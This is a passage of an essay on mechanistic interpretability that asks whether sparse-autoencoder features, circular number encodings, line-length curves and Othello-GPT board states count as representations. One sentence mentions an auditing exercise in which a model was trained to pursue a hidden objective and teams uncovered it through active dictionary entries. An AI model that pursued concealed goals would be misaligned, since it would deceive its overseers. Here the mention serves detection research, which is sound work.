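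Setting an entry to ten times its usual maximum is also weak evidence about what the entry normally does, because such activations don't occur in ordinary use. Setting entries to zero is a better test, and Templeton and colleagues did this with other entries. They gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and measured how much each entry contributed to the answer "sad" as opposed to "happy". The two that mattered most were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which was active on "John feels" although the text had not mentioned sadness. Entries that were more active on average, such as one for the word "alone", mattered less. This is good evidence that the model uses some of the entries as intermediate steps towards an answer. Those entries could still be detectors, since a detector can take its input from another detector.

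### The bridge, or talk of the bridge

The target of the Golden Gate Bridge entry isn't obvious. The simplest candidate is a pattern of tokens, but a Greek sentence, a Chinese sentence and a photograph share no such pattern. Another candidate is the passage the model is reading, in which case a strong activation represents that the passage concerns the bridge. This fits the evidence well, because a passage is much more likely to concern the bridge when the activation is strong.

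The third candidate for what the entry represents is the bridge itself. Indication can't explain how the entry would represent it, because the bridge has been standing since 1937 and is no more likely to exist when the entry is active than when it isn't. A lamp in a control room can represent a particular bridge by lighting up when that bridge closes, because the lamp's state depends on the bridge's. But if the Golden Gate Bridge closed tonight, the entry would have the same activation on any given sentence tomorrow.

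The model might still use the entry to stand for the bridge, if later layers used it to retrieve facts such as the bridge's colour. Researchers could test this with a passage that mentions the bridge and asks what water it crosses. They would replace this entry's contribution with that of an entry for Tower Bridge in London. If the model answered "the Thames", the direction would be working like a name for a particular bridge, and the accuracy of the model's answers would depend on facts about that bridge. The mechanism could still be a lookup that doesn't compare two directions.

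A fourth possibility is that the entry concerns what the model is about to write. Amplifying the entry doesn't help to choose between these options, because a model with a very strong activation would probably keep writing about the bridge whether the activation meant "this passage is about the bridge", "the bridge" or "write about the bridge". For now the passage is the best-supported target, mainly because the evidence from activations concerns passages.

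### Different dictionaries from one network

All of this assumes that an entry in the dictionary is a vehicle in the network. One reason to doubt this is that the entries change with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one entry for San Francisco in the smallest of their three dictionaries, two in the middle one, and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. If all three dictionaries describe the same activations reasonably well, it is hard to say whether the network has one vehicle for San Francisco or eleven.

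Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. They add that the reconstructions may still contain the information, since several entries together can identify a place. For example, an entry for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

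Splitting can also change what an old entry responds to. In the worked example, the entry for bridges is inactive on a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, because that bridge has its own entry, which is active instead. The accurate label for the bridges entry would be "bridges other than the Golden Gate Bridge". This is called *feature absorption*. A researcher who knew the entry only as "bridges" might set it to zero, see no effect on sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information that it is a bridge.

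Dictionaries of the same size also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting values. In dictionaries with about 131,000 entries, only 30% were common to different runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the network truly uses.

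Gerasimov and colleagues studied which entries come back. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model, and counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry in a similar enough direction. The average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That is a much higher share than Paulo and Belrose found, but the network was different and the dictionary was an eighth of the size. They also compared types of autoencoder. These are the results for three that use similar numbers of entries per token:

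| Type | Variation captured | Entries that reappear in at most 5% of runs | Entries that reappear in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The type of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations best is the least reproducible. A dictionary entry that almost never reappears in other runs is a poor candidate for a representational vehicle that belongs to the network, although reproducibility doesn't prove correctness, because every run could produce the same error.

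Removing the entries that rarely recurred damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries. Automatically generated explanations mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases for the unstable entries, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

Across runs, the unstable entries had different directions but covered much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a small artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the entries for features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. An autoencoder can describe positions in a plane with many different sets of directions. This offers an explanation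 for some of the instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable entry. If a network encodes something as a position in a plane, the vehicle is the plane rather than any single direction in it.

### Good labels for random directions

A sparse autoencoder's reconstructions and labels can look convincing even when its dictionary entries are wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

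They then turned to real models and handicapped the autoencoders. In one version the directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In another they began at random and could turn only a little, and in a third the encoder weights were random and fixed. Fully trained autoencoders did scarcely better on the standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
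| How well labels fit the entries | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a property from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise edits to what the model does | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version whose directions could turn a little was less random than it sounds, because each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine of 0.8). That is the angle between "San Francisco" and "Golden Gate Bridge" in the worked example. Still, the labels scored well even though the autoencoder had little freedom to find the network's own directions. In a trained network, almost any direction will be most active on some set of texts that have something in common, so a sensible label is weak evidence that the direction is a vehicle in the network.

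Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 whose weights were still random, and an automatic method could still find high-scoring labels for the autoencoders' entries. Thomas Heap and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2025. By Dretske's account, none of these entries could represent anything, because no process had recruited any part of the network for what it indicates. Stability did distinguish the random network from the trained one, since a much smaller share of its entries reappeared across runs.

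*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that a dictionary can contain an entry with the correct direction that the encoder almost never activates. Removing an entry tended to have a more specific effect the closer the entry was to its target direction, but the correlation was only 0.66, so only an intervention could show which entries had an effect.

Defenders of the method have some good replies. Templeton and colleagues found that randomly chosen entries had much clearer meanings than randomly chosen units. For 82% of the entries they checked, no unit's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry's activity, so the dictionary finds something that a list of units would miss. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which other researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged several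 teams to discover it. One team did so quickly by looking at the entries that were active when the model behaved suspiciously. The dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful in this way.

The doubts therefore count against some entries more than others. An entry with only a sensible label may be just a direction that correlates with something. If it also appears in other dictionaries, and removing its normal activation changes the expected outputs, it is very probably a detector that the network uses. The Golden Gate Bridge entry is a good candidate for such a detector because it responds reliably and has a strong effect when researchers amplify it. Ramsey would call such a detector a relay, while Artiga would say it may well be a representation. On either view, nothing about a single entry by itself makes it part of a map.

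### Distances and angles across the dictionary

The whole set of entries is more promising, because it has a geometry. Researchers usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They compare the decoder's directions rather than the encoder's weights, because the weights only control when an entry is active, while the direction determines what it adds to the residual stream (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026).

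Templeton and colleagues found that the entries closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge were for places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Entries for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were farther away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were farther still. The researchers concluded that distance between directions corresponds roughly to how closely related the concepts are.

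Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on about 16,000 entries for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They grouped entries that tended to be active in the same stretches of 256 tokens, and separately grouped entries whose directions were close together. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. In a second test, they predicted an entry's group from its direction, and the predictions were 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. One large group was mostly active on code and mathematics. With so many entries, even a modest tendency would be many standard deviations from chance, so these figures are a poor measure of how close the match is.

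They had less success with finer structure. They looked for parallelograms, where the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and at first found mostly noise among the entries. In the model's own early activations, some of the noise came from word length, and the parallelograms improved when they removed distractions like this. They say they haven't explained why any of the structure forms.

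Some of this clustering may come from the autoencoder. When an entry splits, the new entries lie close together, so a bigger dictionary will have more clusters of related entries regardless of how the network uses them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that entries had closer neighbours than random directions would, though few neighbours were extremely close. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 entries had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

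Cosines between entries can also shrink towards chance as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared the entries that best matched various beginnings of words, such as "ab" or "ac", in two dictionaries. The median cosine between them was 0.14 in the dictionary with 32,768 entries and 0.008, almost a right angle, in the one with 131,072. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active entries per token, so size may not be the only cause. Still, someone using the angles to judge how these word beginnings are related would reach different conclusions from the two dictionaries.

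### Whether the network responds to the angles

Structure among the directions matters only if the network's success depends on it. The angle between two directions does affect later layers. In the worked example, the cosine between the San Francisco and Golden Gate Bridge directions is 0.8, so a component that reads the San Francisco direction will pick up 0.8 times the activation of the bridge entry, or 2.4 when that activation is 3. The component will therefore respond to sentences about the bridge as it does to sentences about San Francisco, but to a lesser degree.

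This overlap could be useful, since much that is true of the city is relevant to the bridge. If so, the match between angles and relatedness would help explain the network's success, even though no component compares the two directions. The network would then be like the bees in Artiga's painted garden, which benefit from a correspondence that no part of them measures. But the overlap could equally be the interference that Elhage and colleagues describe, a harmful side effect that the network tolerates and filters out where it can.

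Studies favour the second reading for toy networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features from different random starts. The networks arranged their shared features quite differently across their units. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated the effect of such differences on the usual ways of comparing two networks' geometry. If two networks each encode the same 10,000 features in 1,000 units, but in unrelated random arrangements, their similarity score should be only about 0.09 out of 1.

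If two networks perform a task equally well with the same features at different angles, the angles don't explain their performance. The same was true of the order of the thermostat's states. However, the features in these artificial tasks had no relations to one another that the angles could match. The result might be different in a language model, whose features represent related things such as cities and bridges.

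Comparing cosines can't answer the question. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high cosine between entries in two successive layers shows only that they write in similar directions, not that one affects the other or even that they are active on the same tokens. Two entries can also together activate a third even if each has a low cosine with it.

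A decisive experiment would follow the example of the lookup and the subtractor. Researchers would rotate the Golden Gate Bridge direction to be at right angles to the San Francisco direction, and adjust every later component that reads it so that the bridge entry kept its own causes and effects. As a control, they would rotate it by the same angle without changing its angles to related entries. If the model got worse only in the first case, and only where the bridge should inherit something from the city, the model would be exploiting the geometry, at least in Artiga's looser sense. Adjusting every component that reads a direction would be very hard in a large model but feasible in a small one. None of the studies of dictionary geometry described above ran an experiment like this.

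The closest result comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which found that Llama 3.1 8B places days, temperatures and colours along curved shapes. When an activation was moved gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the probabilities of the model's next words also changed smoothly. So later layers respond to where a point lies on the curve. But a fuel gauge's warning lamp also responds to the gauge's position, so the result doesn't show that anything in the model compares two points.

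Bhalla and colleagues also found that autoencoders usually split such a curve among several entries, each active on a different stretch, like "localized detectors". Different sets of entries can cover the same curve, which would help explain why dictionaries differ from run to run. This evidence suggests that a dictionary is a large collection of detectors whose directions loosely match the relations among concepts. No one has shown that the network uses this match. If language models contain something more like a map, it is more likely to be one of these curves than the entries that cover it.

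## Features arranged in circles and curves

A network with only one direction for the day of the week would have to put the days in a line. If Monday were at 1 and Sunday at 7, Sunday would be the farthest day from Monday, although the two are neighbours. On a circle, each day can sit between the day before it and the day after it. Months have the same problem, and so do numbers when only a remainder matters. For example, 7, 17 and 27 have the same last digit, so a circle with ten positions puts all three at one point.

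Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for whether a feature needs more than one dimension. A feature fails if its dimensions vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or if it is a set of alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A position on a circle passes because each coordinate limits the other. For example, a point at the far right can't also be at the top. The test is statistical, and features pass it to different degrees.

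Engels and colleagues applied it to groups of sparse-autoencoder entries with similar directions. Three circular groups ranked in the top 30 of 1,000 from GPT-2, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, an open model, also had circles for days and months.

### Adding by rotation

The clearest case of a network using a circle is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). Clocks do the same with 12, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

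On a clock with 12 positions, the network assigns each number an angle of 30° per unit, and its activations hold the cosine and sine of that angle.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |

To add the numbers, the network has to add the angles, but it has only their cosines and sines. Two identities from school trigonometry solve this. If a and b are the two angles,

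cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is at 60°, the position of 2. In effect, the network starts at 9 and turns through the angle for 5.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the point. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 113 positions, the neighbours would score 0.998, too close to 1 to reliably distinguish them from the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once, each with a different angle per unit. On a second clock with 150° per unit instead of 30°, the neighbours of 2 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both clocks, the answer 2 scores 2, its neighbours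 score 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. Nanda and colleagues found five circles in their network.

They had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. A table of memorised answers has no entries for pairs outside the training data, so the network at first behaved like the lookup program for market days and later like the subtractor.

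### What the ablations establish

Nanda and colleagues removed each of the five circles from the network's output in turn, and the error rose sharply each time. Removing components for other angles did not raise it. This shows that the network uses the circles, but the error would also rise if the network used them as a set of separate codes, since deleting the codes would break the lookup.

Of the network's 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed formulas made of products of sines and cosines. In a second, more informative intervention, Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of these formulas that depend on the *sum* of the two angles, and the network's already tiny error fell by 77%. Those units' contribution to the answer therefore depends on the two positions taken together, and it works for pairs the network was not trained on. This meets Shea's requirement of relation-sensitivity.

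Turning through the angle for one number and then the angle for another leads to the position of their sum, ignoring whole turns of the clock. This relation involves three numbers, whereas distance involves two, and it doesn't depend on closeness on the circle. On the clock with 150° per unit, 1 and 2 are far apart, yet 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 30°, which together make 300°, the position of 2. Exchanging the angles of 5 and 7 on the ordinary clock, however, would make 9 + 5 come out as 4. A researcher who checked only whether neighbouring numbers had neighbouring positions would therefore be testing the wrong correspondence.

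### The pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock algorithm and describes another that similar networks can use, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two positions. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The midpoint between 11 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, at 30°, and doubling that also gives 60°, so the network has to treat opposite directions alike. The method gives no answer for 9 and 3 on this circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

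The algorithm a network learns depends on its width and on how strongly it uses attention, and many networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Both algorithms place numbers on circles, so a picture of the circle can't show which one a network uses. Both also combine two positions, so either would count as relation-sensitive. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different circuits are versions of a single abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures, so the method isn't limited to transformers trained on text symbols.

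### Day and month circles in language models

These networks learned only modular addition. Engels and colleagues tested whether language models also use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

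Engels and colleagues then changed the day represented inside the model. At the token "Monday", for example, they set the position on the circle to Thursday's and replaced everything else in the activation vector with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about Thursday. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle that no ordinary input reaches, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

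This establishes that the position on the circle represents the starting day and that later layers use that position, but it only suggests that those layers rotate it. A lookup table with 49 entries, one for each combination of day and number, would produce the same results as long as each position led to the right row.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models seem to do ordinary addition more like the small transformer does. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models encode each number as a position along a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, like the thread of a screw. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 gives whether the number is odd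 or even.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted activations for the right one. Inserting the whole activation vector raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting only the right number's position on the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a smooth, non-repeating curve with as many adjustable parts. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations.

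Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating around the circles, as a clock hand does. In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the last token. The multi-layer perceptrons of layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this helix into an answer. There is good evidence that the model starts with one helix for each number and ends with one for their sum. How it gets from the two helices to the third is a hypothesis, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate the trigonometric calculation.

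The helix worked almost as well as the full activations for subtracting 23. It did less well for dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, where a fit that assumed no particular shape did better. So the models use the same helix for more than one operation, but they probably also encode numbers in other ways.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) deals with both the month circle and the number circles. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by turning halfway round the circle of twelve months.

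When a model works out which month is six months after August, part of its activations first represents the sum, 14, and not yet the month. Researchers showed this by copying those activations from one prompt to another. When they copied them from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied them from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it often answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of the answers were of these two kinds, and none was a month. The activations also differed for sums of 9 and 21, although both lead to September.

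The circle of months appears at the token "August", but Feucht and colleagues couldn't find it at the last token in layer 18, where the addition happens. It appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has begun to convert the sum. In layer 18, the last token instead has circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10, the same ones as for ordinary sums.

The addition depends on a few neurons in that layer. Setting 28 of them to zero, about 0.2% of the total, cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping these 28 and setting all the others in the layer to zero left it at 86%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In about 17 of the 28, one factor responds to the starting month, day or hour and the other to the number added to it. The trigonometric identities use products like these, so these neurons account for part of the step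 that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate.

Feucht and colleagues also steered the model with probes they had trained only on ordinary sums. For example, given "four months after March", they could set the circles to 6 instead of 7, which should change the answer from July to June. The answers moved to the intended targets across months, days and hours, but they had to make the changed positions ten times their normal size. As with amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge entry, this is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the circles than the copying experiments, in which every activation came from a real prompt.

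These results place the relation-dependent calculation on the number circles rather than on the more striking month circle. Llama 3.1 8B seems to use the month circle as twelve codes that it translates into numbers, and nothing in the experiments requires those codes to be in order. On the number circles, a component responds to two vehicles jointly. The vehicle for 14 also stands for something the question never mentions, which is the nearest thing to off-line use that a language model offers. The findings cover one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions about the relation between two months, such as how many months lie between July and September.

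### The space between Monday and Tuesday

If the weekday circle worked like a dial, a point between Monday and Tuesday would represent a time between them, such as Monday night. Engels and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts but doubt this interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

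They then tested whether the model uses these positions to predict the hour that follows "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. Moving it by the same amount in a different direction, off the circle, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model encodes and uses the time of day somewhere other than this circle.

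Gupta and colleagues tried other text that might fill the gaps. When a sentence left the day uncertain ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday"), the activation moved towards the centre rather than around the circle towards Tuesday. They also collected nearly 50,000 snippets of web text that ended in the name of a day. After they subtracted the shift that each snippet's earlier words caused in all seven days alike, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

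The model's behaviour also changed in steps when Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily round the circle in layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. It changed smoothly only when they intervened near the end of the network, where activations translate more directly into words. A smooth change like the one Bhalla and colleagues saw between Wednesday and Thursday is therefore not enough to show that the positions in between have meanings of their own. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the stepwise pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and that days may be a special case because there are only seven. They didn't test a continuous property such as colour.

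Seven separate points could still work as a map, but someone would have to show that the model uses their arrangement, which could be a by-product of training. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that correlations in the training data can produce circles like this, which might explain why GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic.

### Counting characters in a line

Plain text files often have line breaks at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to work out whether the next word will fit on the line, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model encodes the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Sparse-autoencoder entries each cover one stretch of the curve, and Gurnee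 and colleagues compare them to place cells.

The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to find the current position on the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curves so that the model can compare the current count with the width of the earlier lines and estimate how much room is left. If the lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has 52, a five-letter word fits but an eleven-letter word doesn't.

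Of the language-model cases, this one is closest to the subtractor. The room left on the line is a relation between two lengths, and the model gets it from a relation between two vehicles. A detector for "the line has 52 characters" couldn't provide it alone, because a 52-character line is nearly full at one width and half empty at another. A lookup table would need an entry for every combination of count and width. Gurnee and colleagues also found strings of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. Such errors would be expected if the count has content that can be wrong.

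Looking at the entries alone would not have revealed this. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated parts of the study on open models and found entries that were each most active at a particular position in the line. Automatically generated labels for these entries often missed their role in counting.

### Whether a rotation is only a relay

Someone who thinks the bending strip in a thermostat is only a relay could say that a rotation is also just a relay, though a more complicated one with two inputs, much like Facchin's alarm with a capacitor. The tokens "9" and "5" cause certain activations, the weights multiply and add them, and the result causes the output "2".

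One reply is that every physical process is a chain of causes, including a walker's use of a map, so the objection must be that content adds nothing to the explanation. But each state of the thermostat's strip had its own effect, whereas the effect of the position for 5 depends on the other number. It leads to 2 when the other number is 9 and to 8 when it is 3. Any description of how the network works therefore has to include how the positions combine.

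The sceptic can accept this and add the rule for combining positions to the mechanical description. That description still doesn't explain why the answers are right, including those for the 70% of pairs left out of the training data. They are right because turns of a circle combine in the same way as sums with remainders. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski gave this reply for structural similarity in general, and Ganson gave a similar one for simple detectors, so the reply alone doesn't make rotations special. Rotations are special because a match between relations explains the success here.

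Ramsey would find it hard to reject the rotation as a representation, since he accepts the toy car with the S-shaped groove, and the network depends on how the angles combine just as the car depends on the order of the bends. Facchin's later distinction between a map and a range of states is also less of a problem here than for most activations, because the positions of both numbers are present during the same calculation and the network uses them together.

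Beckmann and Queloz call it principled understanding when a network moves from memorising facts to using a circuit that connects them. A sceptic could agree that this change is real and still say that the circuit consists of relays. Whether the mechanism has content is a separate question from how general it is.

A stronger worry is about what the positions represent. The small transformer learned from 113 arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the network makes them stand for numbers rather than the hours of a 113-hour clock. The correspondence fits both equally well, as the town codes fitted both distances and times. This worry is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The same activations produce "14" in a sum and "February" in a question about months, so different consumers use them in ways that make sense only if they stand for fourteen. Even Facchin allows that states of this kind might meet the job description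 challenge.

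## Board states in game-playing models

Othello-GPT, a small transformer, finds legal moves in Othello although its input never includes a board. To do this, it has to combine the contents of several squares, and which squares matter depends on how they are arranged on the board. Researchers can read the contents of all 64 squares from its activations, but they disagree about whether those activations amount to a model of the board or to 64 separate detectors.

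### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, and it starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if there is a black disc on C3, white discs on D3 and E3, and nothing on F3, Black can play F3 on its turn, which turns the discs on D3 and E3 black.

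Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Each token names the square where a player put a disc. The network receives no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. Most of their work used 20 million synthetic games in which a program picked legal moves at random, so the network learned which moves are legal but not which are good. They trained a second version on about 140,000 championship games.

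On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

These figures concern the network's first choice of move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

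### Reading and editing the position

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to predict from an activation vector whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer of their own were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the computation that derives the position from the moves must happen in the trained network rather than in the probe.

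They then edited the position. In the example above, they might change the activations until the probe classifies E3 as black instead of white. A move to F3 would then trap nothing along the row, so the network should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal. If the edited position had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves. Each illegal move among the network's eight counted as two errors, one for itself and one for the legal move it displaced.

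Judged against the new position, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Since errors come in pairs, at most 60 of the 1,000 test cases contained any after the edit. In another 1,000 cases, which used positions that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06.

Li and colleagues illustrate a case in which they changed a disc at the fifth layer and the sixth layer changed it back. Later layers stopped reversing the change only after the researchers repeated it. The later layers also draw on earlier tokens, which still carried the original position. An edit at one layer could therefore have little effect even though the network uses the position.

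### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white, while the network encodes whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Suppose that the activation along some direction is +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc on D3 gives +1 when Black is about to move and −1 one move later, even if the disc hasn't changed. A linear probe can't identify black discs from a value that changes sign every turn, but a probe with a hidden layer can, because it can take the turn into account.

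Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for probes for black, white and empty. The content of the vehicle for D3 is therefore something like "the player to move owns the disc on D3". Later layers need this information because a move to F3 may be legal for one player but not the other.

With these directions, Nanda and colleagues could edit a square by adding a single vector at each layer:

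| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One square changed, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One square changed, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One disc changes owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One disc removed (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

OthelloGPT doesn't seem to keep a second copy of the board state. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes classified the squares with 99.4% accuracy at the end of layer 5. After the researchers removed the directions that a probe used, a newly trained probe reached only 33%, which is chance for three possible states. This rules out a second linear representation at that layer, but not a nonlinear one.

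Cao and colleagues, citing work by Adam Karvonen, note that similar methods work on networks trained on lists of chess moves. Karvonen and others have also used board-game models to grade sparse autoencoders, since the true position after each move is known. Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT, but Cao and colleagues cite other work in which autoencoders do recover the position. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* used autoencoders to decode a disc's colour and its stability, meaning that the opponent can no longer flip it.

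### A position without a board

A program generated the synthetic games, so no disc ever lay on D3, and the target of the vehicle for D3 can't be a physical disc. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for studying games of this kind, defines a game as a starting position, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how each move changes the position. Given these, a list of moves determines exactly one position. That position is as definite as the sum of two numbers, and a network can represent it incorrectly.

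The unreachable positions are good evidence that the activations represent the board and not only the list of moves, which is all the network receives. No list of moves leads to these positions, so an activation that represented only a list would have nothing to represent there. Yet later layers produced the moves that would be legal in those positions.

The mapping from vehicles to squares is not quite unique. Rotating the board 180 degrees, or reflecting it across either long diagonal, leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The opening C5 becomes F4, E3 or D6, the other three possible openings. Nothing inside the network could show which of these four versions of the board it has learned. The town codes had a similar problem, but here it does little harm, because all four mappings give the same neighbours and lines of squares, and those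 relations determine which moves are legal.

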